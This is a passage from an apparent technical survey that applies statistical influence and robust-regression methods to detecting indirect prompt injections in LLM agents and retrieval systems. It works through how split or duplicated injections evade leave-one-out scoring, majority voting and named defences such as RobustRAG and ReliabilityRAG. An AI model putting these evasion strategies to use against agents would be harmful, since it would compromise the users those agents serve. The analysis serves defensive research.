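A defence may find the parts without removing them. CausalArmor compares whole contexts to detect an injection, but its rewriting model receives only one flagged segment at a time. The model should delete a part that is an obvious command, which would be enough to stop a split injection. But if both parts look like ordinary facts relevant to the request, it might keep both, and the agent would choose again with the whole injection still in its context.

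### Tests against named defences

Few benchmarks include split injections. Most of the nine that Chang and colleagues examined concentrate on single-payload attacks, and multi-payload attacks come mainly from benchmarks designed to study them, such as StepJack. Chang and colleagues also generated 40 new test cases and ran several defences on them, but they varied properties of the attacks other than fragmentation.

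*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with an attack that uses a language model to rewrite an injected instruction in ten ways, one of which disperses it through the surrounding text. The attack then revises failed attempts using feedback from the defence. On average over 13 datasets, it succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, 92% against PromptArmor and 86% against PISanitizer, which removes text that attracts unusual attention from a model. SecAlign++, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, reduced the success rate to 21%. Attention Tracker, a detector, reduced it to 1%, but the system then scored only 0.15 on ordinary tasks, compared with 0.74 without a defence.

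These figures are poor evidence about fragments because they pool all ten strategies. The attack stops at its first success, so in many cases an unbroken instruction may have been what succeeded. Geng and colleagues also put the pieces into one context, which several of the defences process as a whole. Their experiments therefore don't test the weakness of reading segments separately. None of the eight defences in the main comparison uses leave-one-out.

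### Injections that pass both tests

Running leave-one-out and also scoring each segment alone covers two-segment injections, but the combination can miss an injection spread across three. Suppose any two of the three segments are enough to cause the harmful action. In this made-up example, the action's probability is 0.92 with all three, 0.90 with two, 0.002 with one and 0.001 with none.

Removing one segment leaves two, which still have nearly the full effect, so leave-one-out gives each segment a score of 0.02. Reading one segment alone raises the log-probability by only 0.7, because the other two are missing. Yet the joint influence of all three is 6.8. Both tests also miss the four-segment example from the start, which has two copies of each of two necessary parts, because removing one segment leaves its copy in place and reading one alone leaves out the other necessary part.

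Shapley values would give each of the three segments about 2.3, because in every order the second segment added produces most of the increase in probability. A removal test also works if it removes two segments at once. Removing any pair lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.002, a joint influence of 6.1.

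## Deleting groups: multiple-case diagnostics and their cost

Removing two segments at once would expose the three-segment injection above, but a defender doesn't know which two to remove or whether two will be enough. Statisticians had the same problem soon after Cook introduced the single-point distance. They can calculate the exact effect of deleting any chosen group of points, but choosing the group is hard.

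### Cook's distance for a set

For a line through the origin, the one-case deletion formula extends to any set *A* of points:

$$b_{(-A)} = b - \frac{\sum_{i \in A} x_i e_i}{\sum_{j \notin A} x_j^2}$$

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) use this formula in *Finding Most Influential Sets* to explain masking. The numerator adds up the deleted points' pull on the line, and the denominator measures how strongly the remaining points constrain it. Deleting one member of a remote cluster barely moves the line because the other members keep the denominator large. Deleting the whole cluster increases the numerator and shrinks the denominator, so the joint effect can be far larger than the sum of the individual effects.

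Cook's distance for a set adds up the squared changes in all the fitted values, as it does for one point:

$$D_A = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\hat y_j - \hat y_{j(-A)}\right)^2}{p\,s^2}$$

Here *ŷ*ⱼ is the fitted value at point *j*, and *ŷ*ⱼ₍₋A₎ is the fitted value there after deleting *A*. In the twelve-point example, the two bad points score 0.45 each and 220 as a pair. Cook and Weisberg introduced this version in 1980, and they proposed a procedure that checks many sets in *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982).

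The effect is just as large in some real data. In *The Detection of Influential Subsets in Linear Regression Using an Influence Matrix*, Peña and Yohai (1992) reanalysed measurements of a star cluster in which four giant stars lie far from the rest. Deleted one at a time, the giants have Cook's distances of 0.06, 0.14, 0.23 and 0.41, all below the usual cut-off of 1. Deleting the two giants with the largest distances together gives a Cook's distance of 2.22, and deleting all four gives 41.44.

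Andrews and Pregibon's *Finding the Outliers That Matter* (1978) measures how much of the data's spread disappears when a set of points is deleted. For a line through the origin, their statistic compares the product of the sum of *x*² and the sum of squared residuals before and after the deletion. In the twelve-point example, deleting one bad point leaves half of this product, and deleting both leaves none. The statistic identifies remote groups but doesn't show whether they are bad, because a remote group can still agree with the other points.

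Peña and Yohai also tried to find the groups without testing them all. For each point, they recorded how every fitted value changes when that point is deleted. Points that mask one another tend to produce small changes in the same direction, and a standard matrix calculation (finding the eigenvectors) identifies such patterns.

In the star data, the giants' weights all have the same sign and range from 0.25 to 0.61, while the three other stars with noticeable weights have the opposite sign. The matrix can be used to find the group, but it greatly understates the group's effect. Even if the four changes were all in the same direction, combining the single scores this way would give at most 3.0, compared with the true 41.44.

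### How influence changes when another point has gone

Lawrance's *Deletion Influence and Masking in Regression* (1995) studies conditional influence, a case's influence after another case has been deleted. If this influence is much higher than the case's influence in the full data, the deleted case was masking it.

Peña and Yohai's results for Belgium's international phone calls from 1950 to 1973 show such changes. Rousseeuw and Leroy, whose 1987 textbook made these data well known, explain that the figures for 1964–1969 count minutes instead of calls, and that the 1970 figure mixes the two. The table gives Cook's distance for some later years, first with all the data and then after deleting 1964–1969.

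| Years deleted | All data | After deleting 1964–1969 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.05 | 1.43 |
| 1971–1973 | 3.32 | 5.39 |
| 1970–1973 | 6.93 | 0.80 |

The six bad years masked the influence of 1970, which is itself partly wrong. Some of the rise in 1970's score after those years are deleted comes from the scaling, because the remaining data have much less scatter. The group 1970–1973 changes in the opposite direction, losing most of its influence once the bad years are deleted. With all the data, it scores slightly higher than the six bad years, which score 6.74 together, so group deletion alone would not reveal which group to distrust.

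In the data of Hawkins, Bradu and Kass, the order of deletion separates the groups more clearly. The four good leverage points pass an outlier test once the ten bad points are deleted, but the ten bad points still fail it after the four good ones are deleted. This works because the other 61 points are consistent with the good group.

The same idea applies to segments. The conditional influence of segment *t* after removing segment *s* is

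$$\Delta_{t \mid s} = \Delta_{\{s,t\}} - \Delta_s$$

For each of the two copies in the opening example, influence rises from 0.02 to 6.80 when the other copy is deleted. For each of the two necessary parts, it falls from 4.5 to 2.3 when the other part is deleted. A defender who measures influence before and after the deletion can therefore detect copies and parts and tell them apart.

### The number of sets

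Martin, Roberts and Zheng (2010), in *Delete-2 and Delete-3 Jackknife Procedures for Unmasking in Regression*, apply ordinary single-case diagnostics to many reduced data sets, each with two or three points left out, and count how often each remaining point looks unusual. A masked point should stand out in the reduced data sets that omit the point or points masking it.

Even an ideal test can flag an injected segment in only a small percentage of trials. Suppose 20 segments include two copies of an injection. There are 171 ways to leave out two segments while keeping the first copy, and 18 of them leave out the second, so the test flags the first copy 10.5% of the time. With three copies, only one of the 171 leaves out both of the others. With four copies, none leaves out the other three, so the test has to leave out three segments at a time.

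Scoring every segment this way requires running the model with every set of two or three segments removed. The table shows how the number of sets grows.

| Largest set removed | 20 segments | 50 segments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 210 | 1,275 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 20,875 |
| 4 | 6,195 | 251,175 |
| 5 | 21,699 | 2,369,935 |

With 20 segments, CausalArmor would need 22 contexts to test each segment on its own. Testing every set of up to three segments would take about 60 times as many. With 50 segments and a tenth of a second per context, this larger search would take 35 minutes for each privileged action. An attacker can still evade it by adding a fourth copy of the injection, and extending the search to sets of four would make it take twelve times as long.

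*An Adaptive, Automatic Multiple-Case Deletion Technique for Detecting Influence in Regression* (Roberts, Martin and Zheng, 2015) presents an algorithm that takes less computation and doesn't need to know the number of influential points in advance. It concentrates on the data that remain after a deletion instead of the deleted points, which addresses masking, a problem caused by bad points among the remaining data. It then checks the suspects again in a separate step, which can clear good points that swamping has made look bad. *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) describes a 2019 extension to models that select a few predictors from many.

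### Adding up single influences

Scoring each data point once and adding the scores is much faster than testing every possible group. Trying every set of four from 400 observations would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, used the faster approach to ask whether dropping a small share of a study's data could overturn its conclusion. They gave each observation a weight, calculated how quickly the result changed as that weight fell, and selected the observations with the largest effects. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit.

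The final check is to delete the selected observations and rerun the analysis. If the conclusion changes, this confirms that it depends on those observations. If it doesn't change, deleting another set might still change it. Similarly, one extra run can confirm that a particular set of inputs drives an agent's action, but can't show that no other set does.

Added scores can rank groups well. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compares the predicted effects of removing groups of training examples with the effects after retraining. It tests 1,700 groups in each of five data sets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predictions usually understated the size of the effect. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples and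 concluded that the good rankings depend on properties of real data sets. An attacker can create data without those properties.

Exact copies show how large the error can be. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that in linear regression, if a point with leverage *h* appears *c* times, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all copies}}{\text{effect of deleting one}} = \frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

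Adding single effects assumes that this ratio is *c*. Five copies, each with a leverage of 0.10, together have 9 times the effect of one. If each has a leverage of 0.19, they have 81 times the effect. The error grows without limit as the copies' combined leverage approaches 1. Hu and colleagues also describe cancellation, in which two points each have a positive effect but deleting both changes the result less than deleting one.

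A defence that ranked sets by such sums would put the split injection in the opening table (9.0) far above the duplicated one (0.04), although each set has the same joint influence.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* reports such a failure in gene-expression data from 65,539 mouse cells. Deleting 172 of the cells (0.26%) reverses the sign of the relationship between two genes. Two methods that add up the effects of deleting individual cells were each allowed to remove up to 656 cells, and neither reversed the sign. A method that removed one cell at a time and recalculated the scores after each removal found the 172 cells.

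### Removing one at a time

This greedy method, which Kuschnig and colleagues proposed for influential sets in 2021, deletes the most influential point, refits the model and repeats. Each deletion can unmask other points by weakening the cluster that was masking them. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* compared several methods on simulated and real data, and only the version that calculates each single deletion exactly passed every test. It took 76 seconds with 75,000 observations and 50 predictors, while one of the more elaborate methods took about an hour. Hu and colleagues found that recalculating after each deletion also helped with a small neural network that classified handwritten digits.

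However, the greedy method never reverses a choice. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points in which one point has the largest single influence, but the most influential set of three doesn't contain it. The greedy method removes that point first, so it can't find that set. In data from a loan experiment in Mongolia, one such early choice made the greedy sets much less influential than the best sets across a wide range of sizes.

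For this kind of regression, Konrad and Kuschnig found an exact method that avoids the problem. It starts with a guess at the largest possible influence and uses it to score each point, combining the point's pull on the line with its share of what holds the line in place. It selects the *k* points with the highest scores, calculates their true joint influence, and uses the result as the next guess. When the selection stops changing, no other set of that size has more influence. The method usually took three rounds, and choosing 100,000 points out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds. It depends on the simple fraction at the start of this section, and a language model has no equivalent formula.

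Greedy removal is also less promising for text than for regression, where deleting one of several bad points moves the line slightly and that movement can guide the search. Suppose three copies of an injection give the harmful action a probability of 0.93, any two give 0.92 and any one gives 0.90. Removing the first copy lowers the probability by only 0.01, and random variation between harmless segments could easily exceed that. A search that stops when no removal makes a noticeable difference would stop immediately, and one that continues might remove many harmless segments before it reaches the last copy.

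A greedy search could also remove the wrong input first. In CausalArmor's banking example, the exact malicious call depends heavily on the genuine transaction list. The search would remove the list first and stop once the action disappeared, leaving every copy of the injection in place.

### Finding one sufficient set at a time

Delta debugging instead looks for a small set of inputs that is enough to cause the action. Zeller and Hildebrandt described it in 2002 as a way to simplify inputs that make software fail. In one test, it reduced 896 lines of a web page to the single line that crashed a browser.

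When applied to an agent, the method splits the untrusted segments into two halves and tests each half alone. If one half still produces the harmful action, the search continues within that half. If neither does, the method tries smaller pieces and tests the context with each piece alone and with each piece removed. It stops when removing any one of the remaining segments would prevent the action.

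If each half contains a copy of the injection, the first half produces the action by itself, so the method discards the second half and ends with only one copy. The defender must then remove that copy from the original context, check whether the action persists, and run the search again if it does. TracLLM's halving search instead keeps several groups at each round.

Repeated searches still take far fewer tests than trying every set. Finding one copy among 50 segments takes at most about 12 tests, so finding five copies takes about 60, plus a check after each removal. Testing every set of five would take more than two million. The search takes more tests when the action needs several segments, because it often has to try small pieces before it can discard anything. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of segments.

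The method also handles injections that mix copies and parts. If an injection has two copies of each of two necessary parts, the first search returns one complete pair and the second returns the other. If any three of five segments are enough to cause the action, the first search returns three, and the remaining two can't cause it.

The search result depends on how the test defines the harmful action. If the test checks for the exact malicious payment in the banking example, the search returns a copy of the injection together with the transaction list. Removing both stops that exact payment even if another copy remains, so the defender would wrongly conclude that the search was finished. Testing for any payment the user didn't request would avoid this. Delta debugging also needs a known bad action to start from, because given a legitimate payment, it would return the invoice.

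### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues introduced erase-and-check in 2023 for a different attack, in which someone adds tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it. The method erases tokens from the prompt in many ways and runs the filter on the original and every erased version. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

This gives a guarantee, or certificate. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request *P*, and an attacker adds at most *d* tokens to it. One of the erased versions is *P* itself, so the filter will flag it whatever tokens the attacker chose. The guarantee requires that the attacker only adds tokens, and at most *d* of them, that the erasures cover every place they could be, and that the filter flags *P* on its own. The certified detection rate is therefore only as high as the filter's detection rate on unaltered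 harmful requests.

The number of erased versions to check depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a 100-token prompt, the method checks 20 versions to cover up to 20 tokens added at the end, and 1,810 to cover a single unbroken block of up to 20 tokens anywhere. If the added tokens can be scattered, covering even up to three takes 166,750 versions, because the method has to try erasing every set of up to three tokens.

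A similar guarantee is possible for injections, with segments in place of tokens. If an injection occupies at most three segments, deleting every set of up to three in turn will produce at least one context with none of the injection in it. If the agent wouldn't take the harmful action in that context, the deleted set will show a large joint influence, however its segments combine. For 20 segments this takes the 1,350 tests counted above. But the guarantee covers only detection, and many harmless sets will also have large joint influences.

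### False alarms

Testing more sets makes it more likely that a harmless one crosses the threshold. If each test had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, 20 tests would produce at least one false alarm in about 2% of clean contexts, and 1,350 tests would in 74%. Sets that share segments tend to give similar results, so the real increase would be smaller.

Peña and Yohai point to the same problem in regression. An analyst who picks the most extreme set should compare it with the most extreme set of that size that chance would produce, but they note that the distribution of that extreme is unknown. In the phone data, the standard outlier statistic was 5.48 for the six bad years and 6.50 for 1970–1973.

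When an injection is strong, a threshold can separate it from random variation alone. Suppose the influences of 50 harmless segments vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 and add together. The highest single influence would average about 0.45, and the highest for any set of three about 1.15. A threshold of 3 would exclude nearly all such sets and still catch a joint influence of 6.8. A rule that compares each set with the user's request would work less well, since the request may score close to 0.

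Segments that the task needs cause more false alarms. If one of 20 segments is an invoice the user wants paid, 191 of the 1,350 sets contain it, and deleting any of those sets makes the correct payment much less likely. With two such segments, 363 sets contain at least one. Deleting several tool results can also leave a conversation that makes little sense, which lowers the probability of almost any sensible action. If the defence responds by deleting the flagged sets, it may remove information the agent needs to finish the task.

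Conditional influence offers a partial solution. Removing an invoice along with two irrelevant emails has about the same effect as removing the invoice alone, whereas removing both copies of a duplicated injection has a much larger effect than their separate scores suggest. A defence could therefore flag only sets whose joint influence greatly exceeds the sum of their members' influences, and use ordinary leave-one-out for single and split injections. This would avoid flagging the invoice if it is the only source of the account number. If the supplier also put the number in the covering email, the two segments would produce the same pattern as a duplicated injection.

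## High-breakdown estimators and majority voting over retrieved texts

Deletion methods fit all the data first and then look for the points that distort the fit. The main alternative first fits the majority of the points, ignoring whichever points agree least with that fit, and then measures how far every point lies from it. As long as most of the data are good, the bad points barely affect the fit and can't mask one another. The analyst also doesn't have to guess how many points to remove together.

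### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of a sample whose replacement with arbitrary values can move the estimate without limit. For the mean of *n* values, replacing one is enough, because raising one value by a million times *n* raises the mean by a million. For the median of 11 values, it takes six. With five bad values, six good ones remain, and the median (the sixth value in order) can't leave their range. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives the general figures as 1/*n* for the mean and 1/2 for the median.

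The breakdown point cannot exceed one half for any estimator of a typical value that moves with the data, so that adding 5 to every value adds 5 to the estimate. If more than half the values are bad, they could pass for the good ones. Without this condition, a high breakdown point is easy to reach and means little. For example, an estimator that always returns 0 has a breakdown point of 1. Similarly, an agent that ignored all outside text would be immune to indirect prompt injection, but it could not do tasks that depend on that text, such as finding the dental appointment.

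### Least median and least trimmed squares

Least squares regression also breaks down with a single bad observation. Most earlier attempts to fix this had replaced the squared residuals with something less sensitive to large values, but had kept adding them up. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, kept the squares and replaced the sum with a median:

$$\min_b \; \operatorname{median}_i \; e_i(b)^2$$

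For a line with an intercept, this amounts to finding the narrowest strip that covers half of the points. A related method, least trimmed squares, adds up only the *h* smallest squared residuals, where *h* is just over half of *n*:

$$\min_b \; \sum_{i=1}^{h} e^2_{(i)}(b), \qquad e^2_{(1)} \le e^2_{(2)} \le \dots \le e^2_{(n)}$$

In the twelve-point example, a line with slope *b* gives each of the ten good points a squared residual of *b*² and each of the two bad points 100(1 − *b*)². Ten of the twelve values are *b*², so the median is also *b*², which is smallest when the slope is 0. The good points then lie exactly on the line, and the bad points have residuals of 10, compared with 0.476 under least squares. Least trimmed squares gives the same line.

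The slope stays at 0 with up to nine bad points at the same place. With ten, the two groups are equal in size and the slope jumps to more than 0.9. By contrast, the Cook's distance of each bad point starts falling with the second copy.

With more coefficients, the breakdown point is slightly below half. For *n* observations and *p* coefficients (at least two), least median of squares breaks down at

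$$\frac{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor - p + 2}{n}$$

provided the points have no special alignment. For 75 observations and four coefficients, the size of the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data, that is 35 bad points, or 47%.

Rousseeuw also simulated 30 good points around a line with slope 1 and intercept 2, and added a cluster of 20 bad points off to one side. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and its largest residuals belonged to good points. Three robust methods then in use gave almost the same line as least squares. Least median of squares gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09, and it still worked with 26 good points and 24 bad ones.

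This resistance makes the estimator less precise. The error of least median of squares shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as much data, whereas least squares needs only a hundred times as much. Rousseeuw therefore suggested using least median of squares to find the outliers and then running least squares without them. The analyst can also compare the two fits. If they agree, the analyst can trust least squares, and if they don't, the residuals from the robust fit show which observations are responsible.

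### Robust distances and "outliers everywhere"

When each observation consists of several measurements, the usual way to find remote ones is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d_i = \sqrt{(x_i - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x_i - \mu)}$$

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. The formula counts standard deviations from the centre while allowing for correlations. But a cluster of outliers shifts the mean and inflates the covariance, so its members can end up with ordinary distances.

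Robust distances use the same formula with a centre and spread estimated from the majority of the points. The minimum volume ellipsoid method takes them from the smallest ellipsoid that covers about half of the points. The minimum covariance determinant method looks for the *h* points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the half of the data that takes up the least space. It uses their mean and covariance, and scales the covariance up because the tightest half is less spread out than the full data set.

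Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990) proposed plotting each observation's residual from a robust regression against its robust distance. The plot separates ordinary points, points with unusual responses only, good leverage points and bad leverage points. In the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data, the ten bad leverage points lie far from a surface fitted to the majority and the four good ones lie close to it, although all fourteen have large robust distances. Cook's distance had flagged a good leverage point but none of the ten bad ones.

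Hawkins and Cook (1990), in *Outliers Everywhere*, objected that this procedure finds too many outliers. One reason is that analysts often test each point at the 2.5% level, so in 100 clean observations the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92%. Another is that the cut-offs come from an approximation that holds only for very large samples.

Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli (2009) measured the second problem in *Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers*. They corrected every method for the number of tests and ran it on 10,000 clean data sets. The table gives the percentage of these data sets in which each method found at least one outlier, which should be 1%.

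| Method | 100 observations, 5 variables | 100 observations, 10 variables | 1,000 observations, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical distances | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 62.4 | 88.6 | 4.7 |
| The same with reweighting and further corrections | 3.4 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Forward search | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The objection was correct for the basic method in small samples, but better cut-offs remove most of the excess false alarms. Classical distances have the right false-alarm rate but are prone to masking.

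In 1993, Fung suggested a different remedy, treating the robust method's results as a list of suspects. The analyst sets all the suspects aside, then adds them back to the reduced sample and measures how much they disturb it. In a data set of 28 observations, robust methods had flagged four points, or ten with a different cut-off, and Fung's check confirmed only one.

The forward search starts with a small subset chosen to be free of outliers, fits the model to it, and ranks all the observations by their distance from that fit. The nearest ones form the next subset, which is usually one larger, and the process repeats until the subset includes every observation. At each step the analyst records the distance of the nearest observation still outside the subset. A sudden jump in this distance means that only outliers are left.

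Riani and colleagues applied this to six measurements on each of 100 forged Swiss banknotes. The distance peaked when the subset held 85 notes, and further tests confirmed 15 outliers, which a second forger may have made. The distances fell after the peak because the first of the 15 to enter shifted the estimates and made the next look less remote. In more extreme cases, the distances can return to normal by the end, so an analyst looking only at the final fit would see no outliers. Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani (2011), in *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection*, argue that the forward search combines the resistance of robust methods with the controlled error rates of classical tests.

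### When a detection rule breaks down

An estimate can stay accurate while a rule for finding outliers fails, so detection rules need their own breakdown points. *The identification of multiple outliers* (Davies and Gather, 1993) defines an outlier by its position relative to the distribution of the good data. For a normal distribution, the outlier region contains every value more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean. With 20 good values, a cutoff of about 3.0 standard deviations gives a 5% chance that at least one of them falls in the region.

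A rule's masking breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can make the rule miss an outlier, however extreme. Its swamping breakdown point is the smallest fraction that can make the rule flag even a point near the centre of the good data.

A sample of ten contains eight good values (−2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2) and two bad values of 10. Each bad value is 1.83 standard deviations from the mean, below the usual cut-off of about 2.2. Changing both to 1,000 raises this distance only to 1.90, and larger values don't raise it further, so two bad values in ten are enough to defeat the rule. Another rule measures distance from the median in units of the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the values from their median). By this measure, the bad values score 6.3 at 10 and 666 at 1,000, and it takes five bad values in ten to defeat the rule.

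Davies and Gather recommend a rule of this kind, following a suggestion by the statistician Frank Hampel. They found that methods based on robust estimates and methods that test outward from the centre can both reach the highest possible breakdown points, but that the robust ones did better in the worst case.

Robust rules can still swamp good values, meaning flag them as outliers, if many values are tied. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives a sample of 11 measurements, five of which are exactly 1.3. Changing one other measurement to 1.3 makes six of the 11 identical, which reduces the median absolute deviation to 0. Measured in units of that deviation, the remaining five good values are then infinitely far from the median. The same error could occur in an inbox if most of its messages were near-identical automatic notices, since any personal message would look extreme.

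### What an agent's context lacks

An agent that reads all its segments together resembles the mean, since one injected segment can be enough to change its action. A procedure that behaved like the median would be a great improvement, but it would need most segments to be free of injections and to share a pattern. In the dental appointment example, eleven of the twelve emails may be free of injections, but they have little in common. A defence that modelled a typical email and removed whatever differed most from it might well remove the appointment. The invoice in the payment example would be at risk for the same reason.

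Questions with several independent sources come closer to the regression setting. If ten web pages all discuss the highest mountain, each gives an answer, and these answers can be compared even when the pages themselves can't. A defence can therefore query the model once per page and combine the answers.

### RobustRAG

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for texts relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Its defence, RobustRAG, normally has the model read each of ten retrieved texts separately and either answer from that text alone or reply "I don't know". A malicious text can then corrupt only the answer based on it.

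For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards those with low counts. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing the texts again. Another version adds up the next-word probabilities from the separate readings and builds one answer from the totals.

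For some questions, the design gives a certificate, which is a proof that the answer will stay correct whatever the malicious texts contain. Suppose an attacker can insert up to *k*′ texts, which push out the *k*′ lowest-ranked honest ones. If the leading answer among the remaining honest texts is ahead of the next by more than *k*′ votes, the attacker can't overturn it. With ten texts and two insertions, eight honest texts remain. If five answer "Everest", two answer "K2" and one abstains, the answer is safe because the lead of three votes is larger than the number of insertions.

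When one in ten retrieved texts was malicious, Xiang and colleagues certified 71% of Mistral-7B's multiple-choice answers on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news. For short free-form answers, the keyword version of their defense certified 38%. This version was 71% accurate without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system. Under a prompt-injection attack, it was 72% accurate, while the undefended system fell to 5%. Its accuracy against the best possible attack lies between 38% and 72%.

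These tests used 100 questions and small models from 2023, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. The vote-counting argument applies to any model. It also implies that protection must end once enough of the texts are malicious, and certified accuracy did fall to zero when five of the ten were.

### Counting votes for copies and parts

The table shows a simple majority vote over ten texts. In the first four rows, four honest texts each contain the right answer, and any other honest texts are irrelevant and abstain. In the last row, the right answer requires combining two honest texts.

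| Attack | Votes for the wrong answer | Votes for the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete false text | 1 | 4 | Right |
| Three copies | 3 | 4 | Right |
| Five copies | 5 | 4 | Wrong |
| Two necessary parts | 0 | 4 | Right |
| One complete false text, with the right answer split | 1 | 0 | Wrong |

Copies can't mask one another here, because each one adds a visible vote. But they win as soon as they outnumber the honest texts that answer the question, and those may make up far less than half of the total. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) measured what share of the texts from ordinary Google searches contained the correct answer word for word. The average was 26% for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. So in a typical set of ten, only two or three honest texts vote for the right answer. Three copies could match or beat them,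 and the PoisonedRAG attack plants five.

RobustRAG's keyword version can let false answers through even sooner. For short answers, it keeps a keyword if its count is at least 3 or at least a fifth of the number of texts that gave an answer, whichever is lower. With five such texts, the threshold is one, so a single false text among the five would get its keyword into the final prompt, which lists the kept keywords alphabetically without their counts. The model may still choose correctly, but the certificate has to allow for a wrong answer. This probably explains part of the gap between 38% and 71%.

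A split injection fails under majority voting because neither part produces the wrong answer when the model reads it alone. Reading texts separately is therefore a good way to block the attack as long as no later step recombines the parts, although it is a poor way to detect them.

### Voting methods since RobustRAG

ReliabilityRAG uses the separate answers to choose texts, and the model then reads the chosen texts together. To choose them, a second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. ReliabilityRAG drops the texts that yielded no answer and keeps the largest set whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked texts, because getting a malicious page to the top of search results is harder than getting it near the bottom.

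If the contradiction checks are perfect and malicious texts are in the minority, this method selects exactly the honest texts. Shen and colleagues also simulated imperfect checks and found that the method usually held up with about three malicious texts in ten, or seven in twenty. The honest texts must be relevant and agree with one another, because the method selects the largest consistent set. It would therefore select five copies of a false answer over four consistent honest texts.

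With one injected text in last place out of ten, Mistral-7B answered 60% of RealtimeQA questions correctly using ReliabilityRAG, compared with 55% using RobustRAG and 12% without a defence. With four injected texts, the figures were about 52% for ReliabilityRAG and 26% for RobustRAG. But for the test with several injected texts, Shen and colleagues had replaced every irrelevant text with a rephrased version of one that contained the answer. The six remaining texts therefore all contained the answer, which is far more support than an ordinary search provides.

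A split injection could still work when the model reads the selected texts together. If each part includes the correct answer along with its fragment of the instruction, each would agree with the honest texts when read alone and pass the filter, and the final prompt would then contain both parts. This is an inference from the procedure, and the published attacks with several texts don't test it. Shen and colleagues identified a related weakness and designed an attack to exploit it. The contradiction model rarely classifies the answer "A or B" as contradicting another text's answer "A".

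Other methods read small random groups of texts. The default tests in *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieve eight texts, one of them malicious, and sample groups of three. On average, 37.5% of the groups contain the malicious text. With two malicious copies, a majority of groups (64%) would contain at least one. If the injection were instead split into two parts that are both needed, only 11% of groups would contain both. Sampling therefore keeps much of the protection against split injections but is more vulnerable to copies than reading texts one at a time.

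For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG samples pairs of texts, favoring higher-ranked ones. The form of its guarantee that Shen and colleagues work through requires more than half of the pairs to be clean, meaning free of malicious texts. If malicious texts have a combined 10% chance of selection on each draw, each pair has an 81% chance of being clean, and 20 pairs give a clean majority at least 97.9% of the time. The guarantee no longer holds when the combined chance reaches about 29%, because only half of the pairs are then expected to be clean.

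*RADAR* (2026) also obtains one short answer per text and checks whether the answers agree or contradict each other. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) adds checks before the vote, screening texts as they enter the database and ranking them by trust when a question arrives. It explicitly requires that malicious texts be in the minority, and notes that robust ways of combining answers all degrade when this condition fails.

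TrustRAG, as *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes it, treats similarity between retrieved texts as a warning sign instead of as support. It groups the texts by meaning and removes groups that look like an attack, then checks the rest for inconsistencies. This could catch crudely copied malicious texts that would win a majority vote. Shen and colleagues doubt that malicious texts will form a separate group, since attackers can write them to resemble honest ones. Honest news reports of the same event may also be nearly identical, so the filter could remove them by mistake.

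### Tasks that need several texts

Answering the earlier question of whether Alice or Charlie is taller requires combining two texts. When the model reads each text separately, it abstains on both accurate ones, and a single false text wins by one vote to none. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one text can answer. They suggest breaking a harder question into simpler ones and voting on each, but each simpler question may have only one accurate source.

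Reading texts in larger groups recovers some of the lost information. Using groups of three eliminated a seven-point accuracy loss on RealtimeQA in one version of RobustRAG. But ten texts make only four such groups, so two malicious texts in different groups can corrupt half the votes.

The loss of quality from reading texts separately is clearest in biographies, since a good one combines details from many texts. With no attack, Mistral-7B's biographies scored 78.4 out of 100 for quality without a defence and 64.8 with RobustRAG's keyword version. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, which used a different scoring method, ReliabilityRAG scored 73.5 and the undefended system 72.9. ReliabilityRAG avoids the loss because its final prompt combines the texts, but this would also allow the parts of a split injection to work together.

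An agent's tasks often have only one honest source for each fact. Suppose the agent reads each of the twelve emails separately and votes for any action that email prompts. The dentist's email produces one vote for adding a calendar entry, the injected email produces one vote for sending the bank statement, and the other ten produce none. The vote is tied, and a second copy of the injection would make it two to one for sending the statement. Requiring three votes for any action would block both copies, but it would also stop the agent from adding the appointment.

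## AttriGuard and MELON: testing all untrusted content at once

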